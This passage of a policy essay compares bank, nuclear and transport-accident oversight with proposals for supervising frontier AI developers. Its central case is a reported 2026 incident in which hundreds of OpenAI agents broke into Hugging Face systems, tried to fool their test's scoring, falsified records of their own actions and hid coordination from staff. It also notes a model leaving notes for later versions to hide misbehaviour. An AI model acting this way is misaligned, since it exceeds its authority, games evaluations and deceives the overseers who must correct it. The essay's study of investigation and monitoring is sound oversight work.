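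The Portuguese inspections were much larger. Portugal took an international rescue loan in 2011, and its lenders and central bank wanted to know how sound the banks were. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, by Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, examines two rounds of inspections at the eight biggest banking groups. The 2012 round covered loans to construction, real estate and closely linked businesses, and the 2013 round covered all corporate loans. Inspectors went through individual credit files, talked to loan officers, and could get information from borrowers.

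Inspectors had picked these banks for their size, so the researchers could not simply compare them with smaller ones. Instead, they looked at borrowers that used several banks and made three comparisons at once: before and after the inspection, failing and healthy borrowers, and inspected and uninspected banks. If Δ is the change in the chance that a bank increases its lending to a borrower, the effect they measured is

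(Δ failing − Δ healthy) at inspected banks − (Δ failing − Δ healthy) at other banks.

The 2013 inspections reduced a failing company's chance of getting more credit from an existing lender in any quarter by an estimated 3.7 percentage points. That chance was otherwise about 18 percent, so the inspections cut it by about a fifth. The estimated reduction was somewhat larger when the researchers compared only the four smallest inspected banks with the four largest uninspected ones. The inspected banks had to admit that their loans were worth less than they had claimed, which gave them less reason to prop up failing borrowers. Nobody ordered them to stop lending to any particular company.

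The 2012 round of inspections changed how banks treated failing companies, but only in the sectors that the inspectors had examined. A government that inspected how an AI developer tests for biological risk should therefore not assume that the company will also improve its tests for hacking risk.

### Which part of the visit did it

Both studies show that visits change what banks report, but neither isolates the reason, because inspectors read files, asked questions, challenged valuations and made banks recognise losses during the same inspection. Neither study measured how many bad loans the inspectors would have found by reading the same files in their own offices. In Italy, the main extra information was documents, so the advantage of visiting may have been that inspectors, rather than the bank, chose which ones to read.

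Newer research suggests that the orders that follow a visit also matter. *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk* (Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, 2026) compared two ways of checking property loans at large euro area banks. Inspectors visited 22 banks for up to three months each, supervisors reviewed 15 others in depth from their desks, and another 44 banks had neither.

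After the visits, the money that banks set aside rose by 12 to 15 percentage points as a share of their bad property loans, compared with the 44 other banks, and stayed higher for at least two years. After the desk reviews, the share rose at once but fell back within six months. Supervisors had chosen banks partly by risk, so the researchers call these results associations, not proof of cause. In their data, visits led to 297 required or recommended measures, or 13.5 per bank, and desk reviews led to 76, or about five per bank. The visits' effect may have lasted because inspectors found more problems, ordered more measures, or both.

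Supervisors can also get banks to correct their reports without visiting. Brazil's central bank uses software to support its supervision, and Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik (2025), in *The disciplining effect of bank supervision*, found that the resulting interventions led banks to reveal inconsistencies in the risks they had reported. According to Bisetti (2017), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced its off-site surveillance of some US banks, those banks made more use of the leeway in accounting rules to shape their reported profits ("earnings management"). So a government that sends inspectors to an AI company would still need off-site staff to read the company's reports.

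A company that knows when inspectors are coming can also change its behavior temporarily to look safer. *Stressed Banks* examined the European Central Bank's review of banks' assets, which was announced in advance. Banks sold riskier securities after the announcement and bought risky ones again once the review was over. An AI developer could similarly restrict what its internal agents may do during the week of a visit. Logs from the weeks before and after would reveal this if inspectors asked for them.

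### Knowing and not acting

The studies in Italy and Portugal looked at teams that left after doing a defined job. The best-known failures of bank supervision, however, happened under officials who had overseen the same banks for years.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision of banks. His 2009 report, which drew on interviews with the Fed's staff, concluded that supervisors had been too deferential to banks, and so less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. Within three weeks on the job, one employee had seen capture set in, meaning supervisors drifting towards the interests or outlook of the banks they oversaw. Staff were also afraid to contradict their bosses, and the search for consensus weakened their findings.

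Interviews after a disaster are imperfect evidence, because people remember the warnings that turned out to be right. We can't use them to measure how much damage deference did. But Beim probably could not have learned about the deference from the Fed's files, since examiners leave little record of findings they decide not to press.

The New York Fed reorganised its supervision in 2011. It had more risk specialists each work on a single bank for long periods, and told teams to study how a bank made its money as well as how it controlled its risks. It later began moving teams out of the banks' buildings. Team members had spent roughly 90 percent of their hours on site for a decade, but by 2014 this had fallen to about 55 percent. Eisenbach and colleagues give two reasons for the move: examiners could now reach the banks' internal systems remotely, and working together at the Fed would help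 them share information and stay independent.

Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, the day after its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. Examiners had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank had become as it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, according to a review of its own supervision that the Federal Reserve published seven weeks after the failure. But they had made 31 supervisory findings that were still unresolved when the bank failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Supervisors had spent months gathering evidence and building agreement for stronger action, which they were still preparing when the bank collapsed.

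The bank had also changed the assumptions in its own risk model so that it showed less risk from rising interest rates. The Federal Reserve's general approach is vulnerable to such changes because it makes each bank responsible for identifying its own risks and has examiners check that it does so properly. A frontier developer could do the same by raising the threshold at which it considers a model dangerous. There are established ways to measure a bank's exposure to interest rates, but no agreed way to measure how safe an AI model is.

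Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors already knew enough to demand changes sooner, so better questions would have helped only a little. This suggests that governments overseeing AI should decide in advance which findings should lead to action and by when. If officials learn in March that a developer can't reliably monitor its internal agents, but take until November to agree on a response, the company may have replaced those agents several times by then.

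### Living next to the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. The inspectors have offices on site and the same access as plant employees, who may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is on the way.

Resident inspectors did not prevent a near-disaster at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the high-pressure water.

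A 2004 investigation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the resident inspectors knew about acid deposits on the lid and about air monitors clogged with the same material. But they did not realise that these could signal serious damage, so they did not fully pass on what they had seen to colleagues who might have understood it. The company later admitted that employees had given the Commission false information, and agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million.

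An inspector at an AI developer could easily be in the same position. She might hear that a model has started leaving notes for later copies of itself, and not know whether this is a harmless way of saving work or a sign that agents are coordinating. She would need either the expertise to tell the difference or a habit of reporting oddities to someone with that expertise. Davis-Besse is a single case, though, and plants where a resident inspector caught a leak early don't get the same attention.

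### Proposals to supervise AI developers

Peter Wills makes the case for treating AI companies more like banks. In the scheme that Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes, the law would forbid companies to train models above a certain amount of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would have two kinds of power:

- To find things out: they would receive regular reports, request more information when something worried them, read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at all levels.
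- To act: they could give informal advice, require changes to a model, delay its release and, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

This kind of supervision would fill most of the gaps in the laws covered so far. Supervisors could ask follow-up questions, which California's officials can't do, and interview staff about a model, which Europe's officials can't require. They would also learn about a model's new abilities while it was still inside the company, and the company would no longer decide alone whether to release a risky model.

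Wills argues that supervision suits AI because many of the worst risks are still speculative and nobody yet knows which rules to write. Officials could begin by gathering information and passing good safety practices from one developer to another, and become stricter only if they found serious danger. This is a good argument for the power to ask questions but a weaker one for the power to act. If nobody knows what a law should prohibit, officials may not know when to delay a model either, though they would have more information than the legislators did.

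Some advocates also want to copy bank supervision's use of a permanent team for each institution and a constant flow of information. The developer's monitoring systems could send alerts to officials automatically, much as software already scans American securities trades for signs of manipulation. The team would meet regularly with the developer and sometimes investigate one subject in depth, for example by repeating a safety test that had a surprising result. It would learn how the developer really makes decisions. It could also notice changes between releases, when a developer may be using its most capable models only internally.

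These advocates mostly see no need for officials to be stationed permanently at the company. Nuclear inspectors have to be near the pumps and valves, but officials can examine logs, messages and test results remotely, as bank examiners increasingly do. Among bank regulators, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, tends to keep staff at the largest ones, while British regulators tend not to. The main exception for AI would be work that needs full access to a model's inner workings, which officials should do on the company's premises so that no copy of the weights ends up on a government server.

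This argument seems right for anything the company has recorded, but less convincing for what employees know and have not written down. An engineer may mention a strange result to an official she sees every day, but she is unlikely to arrange a video call with the government to talk about it. No study has compared resident teams with equally large remote ones, so nobody knows how often residents learn things this way, or whether the benefit is worth the greater risk that they come to think like the company.

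### Objections and remedies

Regulatory capture is the most serious objection, because supervisors have so much discretion and exercise it largely in secret. An official may go easy on a company that could later hire her at several times her salary. She may also come to share the outlook of the clever, friendly people whose help she needs every day.

Bank regulators have tried many remedies. The Federal Reserve moves the head of each large-bank team at least every five years, with rare exceptions, and the New York Fed applies the limit to the whole team. In practice, team leaders there stayed for an average of only 2.3 years. Eisenbach and colleagues explain that rotation is meant to bring in people who do not share the team's assumptions, but they offer no evidence that it makes supervisors tougher. A supervisor who leaves after two years also takes much of her knowledge of the company with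 her. Requiring officials to wait before joining a company they supervised, and assigning an official to argue against the team's conclusions, are sensible ideas that similarly lack evidence.

The evidence is better for having a second agency examine the same company. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this schedule in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the two treated the same banks, and found that federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. A company's rating therefore depends partly on who examines it, and a second agency can reveal this. The difference does not prove that the state examiners were captured, because they may have had less expertise or worried more about the local economy.

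Visiting teams may have a similar advantage. The Italian inspection teams had local knowledge and a leader from outside, and the euro area teams were independent of the banks' regular supervisors. Banks' accounts became more cautious after both kinds of inspection. The studies did not test whether independence was the reason, but an AI supervisor could reasonably assign a standing team to each developer and also send in outsiders once or twice a year.

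This discretion also worries companies. Wills acknowledges that supervisors could make arbitrary or biased decisions, that companies may not know how to comply, and that overzealous officials could block useful products. He would limit supervision to the most capable systems and the most serious risks. Banks get some further protection because several layers of officials review a finding before the Federal Reserve takes enforcement action. This makes arbitrary decisions less likely but slows supervisors, who acted too slowly at Silicon Valley Bank. A regulator could reduce the trade-off between speed and review by allowing temporary measures that take effect immediately and lapse unless senior officials confirm them. There is no evidence yet on how well this would work for AI.

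A supervisor that collects secrets from every developer is an attractive target for attackers. In April 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that intruders had accessed staff emails containing highly sensitive information about the condition of banks. Examining models at the company would keep the weights out of such a breach, but it would not protect the officials' own notes, and a list of weaknesses in five companies' safeguards could be nearly as useful to an attacker as the weights. Wills rightly calls for robust systems to prevent leaks and attacks, and the breach suggests that governments can't assume their existing security is good enough.

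Supervision also needs a lot of people. In 2014, the New York Fed had the equivalent of 12 team members and nine risk specialists for each of its largest companies. Teams of that size for five frontier developers would need about 105 people, while the European AI Office had 40 people working on AI safety in June 2026. Even rich countries often lack enough staff to supervise banks. *Good Supervision*, an International Monetary Fund paper, reviewed 60 assessments of countries' banking oversight and found that on-site inspection was the second-weakest supervisory technique in advanced economies, partly because supervisors had limited resources and relied too much on off-site work (cited in ECB, 2025).

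Inspections of AI developers would be easier to fund than to staff. Financial regulators commonly charge the companies they supervise, and AI developers could afford such a fee. In Portugal, 58 central bank employees and 289 outside auditors spent 153,000 hours on the inspections, which Bonfim and colleagues estimate may have cost around €10 million. The inspectors found that banks needed to set aside almost €2 billion more for losses. Portugal could hire most of its inspectors from accounting firms that already knew how to value a loan. A government that wanted 289 people who could assess a frontier model would have to recruit many of them from the companies it would inspect.

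## Outside investigators at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let in three outside researchers for six days to study what it calls the first known attack by a group of AI agents acting without authorisation. By comparison, Portugal used 347 people to inspect its banks.

The agents ran on two models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability in July 2026, with some safeguards switched off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and the other was an internal research model. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems without being instructed to.

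### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It locked the agents out on 13 July and publicly disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, describes what followed. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's security software raised an alert about separate agent activity inside OpenAI's own network. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies connected the two incidents by comparing what each had found.

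OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July and promised a technical report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI said the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a hacking test. On 29 July, OpenAI added that two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, would help assess how the models had behaved. The security company CrowdStrike was already helping to check OpenAI's account of the intrusion. It was among the outside experts OpenAI's lawyers had brought in to assist them, an arrangement companies often use so that they can claim legal privilege over what the experts find.

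### The terms of the visit

The three visitors were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the same day that OpenAI published its own. Their report explains the terms of their access in unusual detail.

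The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the attack: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much damage the agents had done, and how well OpenAI had investigated and responded.

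The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask staff for each set of data. They also could not run the research model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps from that period.

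OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. In a private version, the investigators had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 of them to appear word for word, citing its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they could not describe, and they wrote that it had not. This is a useful safeguard because readers would at least learn that an important gap existed.

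OpenAI commented on emphasis and tone as well as confidentiality, and the investigators changed some of the wording. They admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their conclusions. Gujarat's pollution auditors had a similar reason to please the plants that hired them, although METR and Redwood risked losing future access rather than a fee.

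### Why they went back twice

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but the investigators made three. Their conclusions changed each time because the evidence had changed. Most of the evidence was transcripts, which record what an agent did and how it reasoned, and messages the agents exchanged on an improvised board.

| Visit | What OpenAI supplied | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
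| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 message board entries, then about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day | Little with confidence, because they did not know how complete the data were |
| 5–6 August | Explanations of how staff had put the data together, and more time with it | How agents reasoned about the ethics of the attack, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
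| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen | How the main projects developed, and that agents had falsified some records of their own actions |

The first 285 or so transcripts were genuine as far as the investigators could tell, but staff had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out what this selection had missed, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

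With the larger set of transcripts, they could match 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent, although in six cases they couldn't find the exact action that produced the message. A sample of 100 with one failure is good but not conclusive. If agents outside the set had written a share m of all messages, the chance of at most one failure would be

(1 − m)¹⁰⁰ + 100m(1 − m)⁹⁹,

which falls to 5 percent when m is about 0.047. So the sample makes it unlikely that more than about 5 percent of the messages came from agents the investigators never saw. It can't reveal agents that never posted on this board.

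On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader collection of data, and OpenAI replied that assembling it would take substantial extra time. The investigators agreed to continue without it as long as they could describe what was missing. In their next draft, they warned that they had probably seen only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited them back to examine a more complete set. The prospect of publishing that warning may have changed the company's mind, or its staff may have needed the extra days to assemble the data.

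If a government had written to OpenAI asking for transcripts of the attack, it might well have received only the first 285. Even if all of them were authentic, officials would have missed most of what happened. The investigators discovered the problem because they could ask how staff had chosen the files, check the answer against another record, and make a new request.

### What the outsiders added

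The report's most widely noticed finding was that about 700 agents had joined the attack. People had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Only two models were involved, but OpenAI was running tens of thousands of copies of them as separate agents. The investigators found that about 1,200 of these agents had used the message board.

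Wijk and colleagues also corrected OpenAI's explanation of the agents' motive. In its August report, OpenAI still wrote that the agents expected Hugging Face to hold solutions and other material relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. Many had an impossible task and had already found a way to produce the right answer by cheating. They believed the scoring system would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they were looking for a way to fool it.

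The evidence for this comes from 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. Scoring was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. An AI model assigned these labels, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. They also consider the two motives hard to separate. The correction is therefore one of emphasis, but it affects how a developer should respond. A developer can protect itself from agents trying to get the answers by hiding them better, but if agents are trying to deceive whoever marks their work, it also has to doubt the results of its other tests.

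The investigators found two more things that should concern anyone who relies on a developer's logs:

- At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, contained actions that agents had deliberately misreported. All of these were small experiments, but the investigators could not rule out larger falsifications that they had failed to notice.
- Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Only three to six considered telling a human about any of the misconduct, and none did.

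*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the two reports, points out that OpenAI's report contains almost no direct quotations showing what the models or the company's employees were thinking. The outside investigators provided such quotations for the models.

OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its own report, but the investigators did not see that report in advance or check its claims. The two reports seem to conflict on at least one detail. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14, though they may have been counting different things.

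### What the logs could not explain

The investigators got most of their findings about the agents from records, which showed how many took part, what they did and in what order, and what reasons they gave. Employees provided context, such as how they had selected the data. OpenAI's setup turned out not to include the check that the agents had spent days trying to defeat, so they could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

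Employees also told the investigators two things they could not have learned from the July transcripts alone. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they so readily accepted assignments from each other. Several employees said that these models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The agreement ruled out investigating how the behaviour arose in training, so the investigators could not pursue the questions this raised.

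Readers cannot separate all the findings this way. The investigators often attribute statements to OpenAI or to a researcher, but they do not publish a record of the interviews, and many of their conclusions probably depend on both kinds of evidence.

What they were not allowed to investigate at all was how people at OpenAI had handled earlier warnings, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) picked out as its headline. For this the public has only OpenAI's own chronology:

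- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were using a message board during a hacking test. The employees on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Staff found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service, took it offline and fixed the weakness.
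- On 7 July, the hacking tests resumed. The next day, agents set up the message board they would use in the attack.

OpenAI adds that when it made these repairs, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. Some employees already knew about the board on 27 June, more than a week before the repairs. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says it is reviewing its procedures separately.

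Officials trying to prevent another incident would want to know how this information got lost. They would need to ask the employees on call what they thought they were looking at, whom they told, and what would have persuaded them to stop the test. They would also need to ask the managers who approved the restart what they knew about the earlier alert. Internal messages may answer some of these questions, but probably not all. The investigators were in the building and could talk to staff, but the terms of their visit excluded the subject on which interviews would have been most valuable.

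### More evidence than anyone could read

The investigators could not have read all the transcripts themselves. Many ran to several million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, each about three-quarters of a word. Even if the average was one million tokens, the 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to finish.

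The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could by hand. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up roughly 5 percent of the agents involved. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine maintenance, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

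Using another company's model would reduce shared blind spots, but OpenAI might refuse to show its transcripts to a competitor's model. A government could avoid this by running a model on its own computers, or on OpenAI's premises under government control. It would also need to measure the model's errors, for example by having people read a random sample of transcripts in full and comparing their notes with the model's.

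### METR's method and Anthropic's incidents

METR had proposed a more thorough kind of investigation before it went to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to systematically log incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. These investigations should establish what motives led to the behaviour and how training and the conditions of use produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigations or at least review them.

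The proposal included three questions that OpenAI's terms left out. The first was whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, which investigators would need transcripts from other periods to answer. The second was whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which would probably require experiments on the model. The third was how the behaviour arose in training, which would require training records and access to the people who designed the training.

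METR got broader terms from Anthropic, whose models had gained access to the open internet during four hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but it had set up the tests incorrectly. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the incident periods and to employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation was to last eight weeks, and the two sides could extend it. These terms should let METR look for a pattern and follow up on what employees tell it, both of which the team at OpenAI could do only to a limited extent.

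Anthropic's incidents also show that questioning staff can miss problems that only a search of the records would reveal. The company searched about 481 million transcripts to find the incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One dated from January but wasn't discovered until August. If an official had asked Anthropic's staff in the spring whether a model had ever got out of a test, they could honestly have said no.

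### Investigation by invitation

Everything METR and Redwood learned at OpenAI depended on the company's consent. OpenAI was fairly generous, supplying more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice inviting the investigators back during a crisis. But no law required any of this, and no government official took part. Leicht, who writes about AI policy, objects that investigators got "all of six days" and then had to explain everything they had not been allowed to do. A commenter on an online copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, said that OpenAI should not get credit for an independent investigation until it grants the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has.

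That board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States, doesn't need an invitation. Its investigators can enter accident sites, inspect records, and compel people to testify or hand over evidence. They get technical help through the party system, in which manufacturers, airlines and unions send experts, but not lawyers or insurers, to work on the investigation. The parties help establish the facts and may propose conclusions, but the board writes the analysis and decides the probable cause. It does not assign blame or impose penalties, and nobody can use its final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Under a similar system, OpenAI's engineers would still have explained the logs to the investigators, but the company would not have chosen the dates, excluded its own response or edited the report.

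Separating the investigation from blame would especially help with the questions about 27 June. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, so an employee who advised against stopping the test now has good reason to talk to a lawyer before anyone else. She might answer a safety investigator more frankly if the investigator could not punish her. But she would still worry about her job, and the facts she revealed could lead a prosecutor to other evidence.

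Because developers replace their models quickly, an AI investigation board would have to work faster than the Transportation Safety Board, which often takes a year or more to publish its final report. The AI board could publish the basic facts within weeks and the causes later, but it would need the power to make companies preserve logs and a working copy of the model from the day of the incident.

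Leicht would rather have the US government send in organisations like METR than its own staff, because these organisations have the expertise and already know the people at the companies. He accepts that this familiarity could make them too lenient, but expects them to become tougher once the government guarantees their access. The investigators' worry about discouraging future invitations suggests he is right. A guarantee would remove that worry, but other causes of leniency would remain.

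## Embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and had six days there. An embedded assessor stays for weeks or months, so may be present before anything goes wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded assessors.

Companies used to bring in outside evaluators only shortly before a model's release, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Apollo Research tests whether models covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. In a post of 29 September, it argued that this was too late, because tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the Hugging Face attack, where the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

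Testers also can't answer some questions by examining the finished model. If a model lets people shut it down in every test, it may be reliably obedient, or its developer may have trained it to do well on that kind of test. John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, said in TecnoAndroid that evaluators need employee-level access, including access to training data, to tell the difference.

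### From pledges to contracts

The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his pledge on 12 September in an essay arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* compares that phrase with what followed.

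On 18 September Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access "comparable to an employee's". Evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff. They would also check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, and could report incidents.

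This describes the job well but does not yet set out terms. Anthropic said it was still working out many of the details, and that nobody had set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers.

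Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture says it will go towards "building AI safely", which could cover a great deal besides evaluators.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The AI newsletter thezvi quotes the agreements' terms at length. In the table, alignment means whether a model does what its developers intend, and a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results on tasks it attempts.

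| Assessor | Task | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture (Faculty), at Anthropic | Test models and safeguards, and assess alignment | Comparable to an employee's, with details still open | No settled rules |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
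| METR, at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, supporting documents, approved staff | Findings, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
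| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Study models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo Research has the most elaborate task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four subjects, which OpenAI has turned into claims for Apollo to check: that training did not reward subversion, that models do not show it under demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI already has reason to worry, because it had published findings that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

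METR's scope is narrower, limited to the chosen training run, but it has more freedom there. It sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments, so it can follow up unexpected findings without negotiating a new question.

Transluce's narrower aim, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is to learn how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. Transluce and OpenAI intend a second stay of about eight weeks in early 2027 to examine how test results inform decisions to release a model. That would bring an outsider closer to OpenAI's decision-making than anything in the current agreements.

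Goodfire's work is harder to call an assessment. Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its models, which thezvi compares to contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a government could learn little from it unless Goodfire published its findings.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but thinks pooled or government money should eventually replace this arrangement. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It can do without that money because it raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to CNBC (2026), compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. News coverage of the November agreements has focused on access, and it is less clear who is paying for the other three engagements.

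### The rules for talking to staff

Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has selected, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches an Apollo researcher, the researcher must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo may publish information based on discussions with employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

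An approved list protects trade secrets and keeps a small team of visitors from interrupting hundreds of engineers. Apollo Research has little basis for objecting to the principle, since its own rule is to share sensitive information with as few people as practical. But the list also lets the company choose whom Apollo interviews. METR and Redwood could use a random sample of messages to check OpenAI's choice of transcripts, but Apollo can't check the list this way because it can't draw a random sample of engineers.

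Suppose five of OpenAI's researchers know about a fault, and OpenAI approves one researcher in 20. If it chose them at random, the chance that the list included at least one of the five would be about

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

A company that wanted Apollo to find the fault would do much better than this by approving the people who worked on the relevant system, but one that didn't could easily do worse.

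The rule about unapproved contact gives OpenAI a chance to stop a leak, correct a misunderstanding or keep an unrelated grievance out of the assessment. It also removes an employee's anonymity when she needs it most, such as when she thinks a manager ignored a warning and doesn't want her employer to know that she has raised it.

Critics sometimes underrate the case for the attestation rule. Engineers can be wrong about what other teams do, and publishing a rumour would mislead readers as well as hurt the company. But the rule does the most harm where no records exist, for example when a scientist objected to a release at a meeting and nobody took notes.

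Another limit concerns employees' messages to each other. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that "nobody has access to internal Slack". Restricting access protects private conversations and commercial secrets, and staff might write less openly if they knew outsiders were reading. But messages written at the time are often the best evidence of what people knew. For instance, they would show how the employees on call discussed the agents' message board in June, before anyone knew it would matter.

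Von Arx also said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to meet people who are not on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Both options are useful, but the company has the final decision in each case.

### One remark and where it can go

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher over lunch, "We switched off one of the monitors for the last ten days of that run, because it kept raising false alarms." If she is right, Apollo may have to qualify any conclusion that monitors would have caught subversive reasoning.

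If the employee isn't on the approved list, the researcher has to tell OpenAI before asking her anything further. OpenAI may approve a meeting, and she will then speak knowing that her employer arranged it. She may also decide that the matter was unimportant. The lunch was still useful, because the researcher now knows which ten days of records to ask for.

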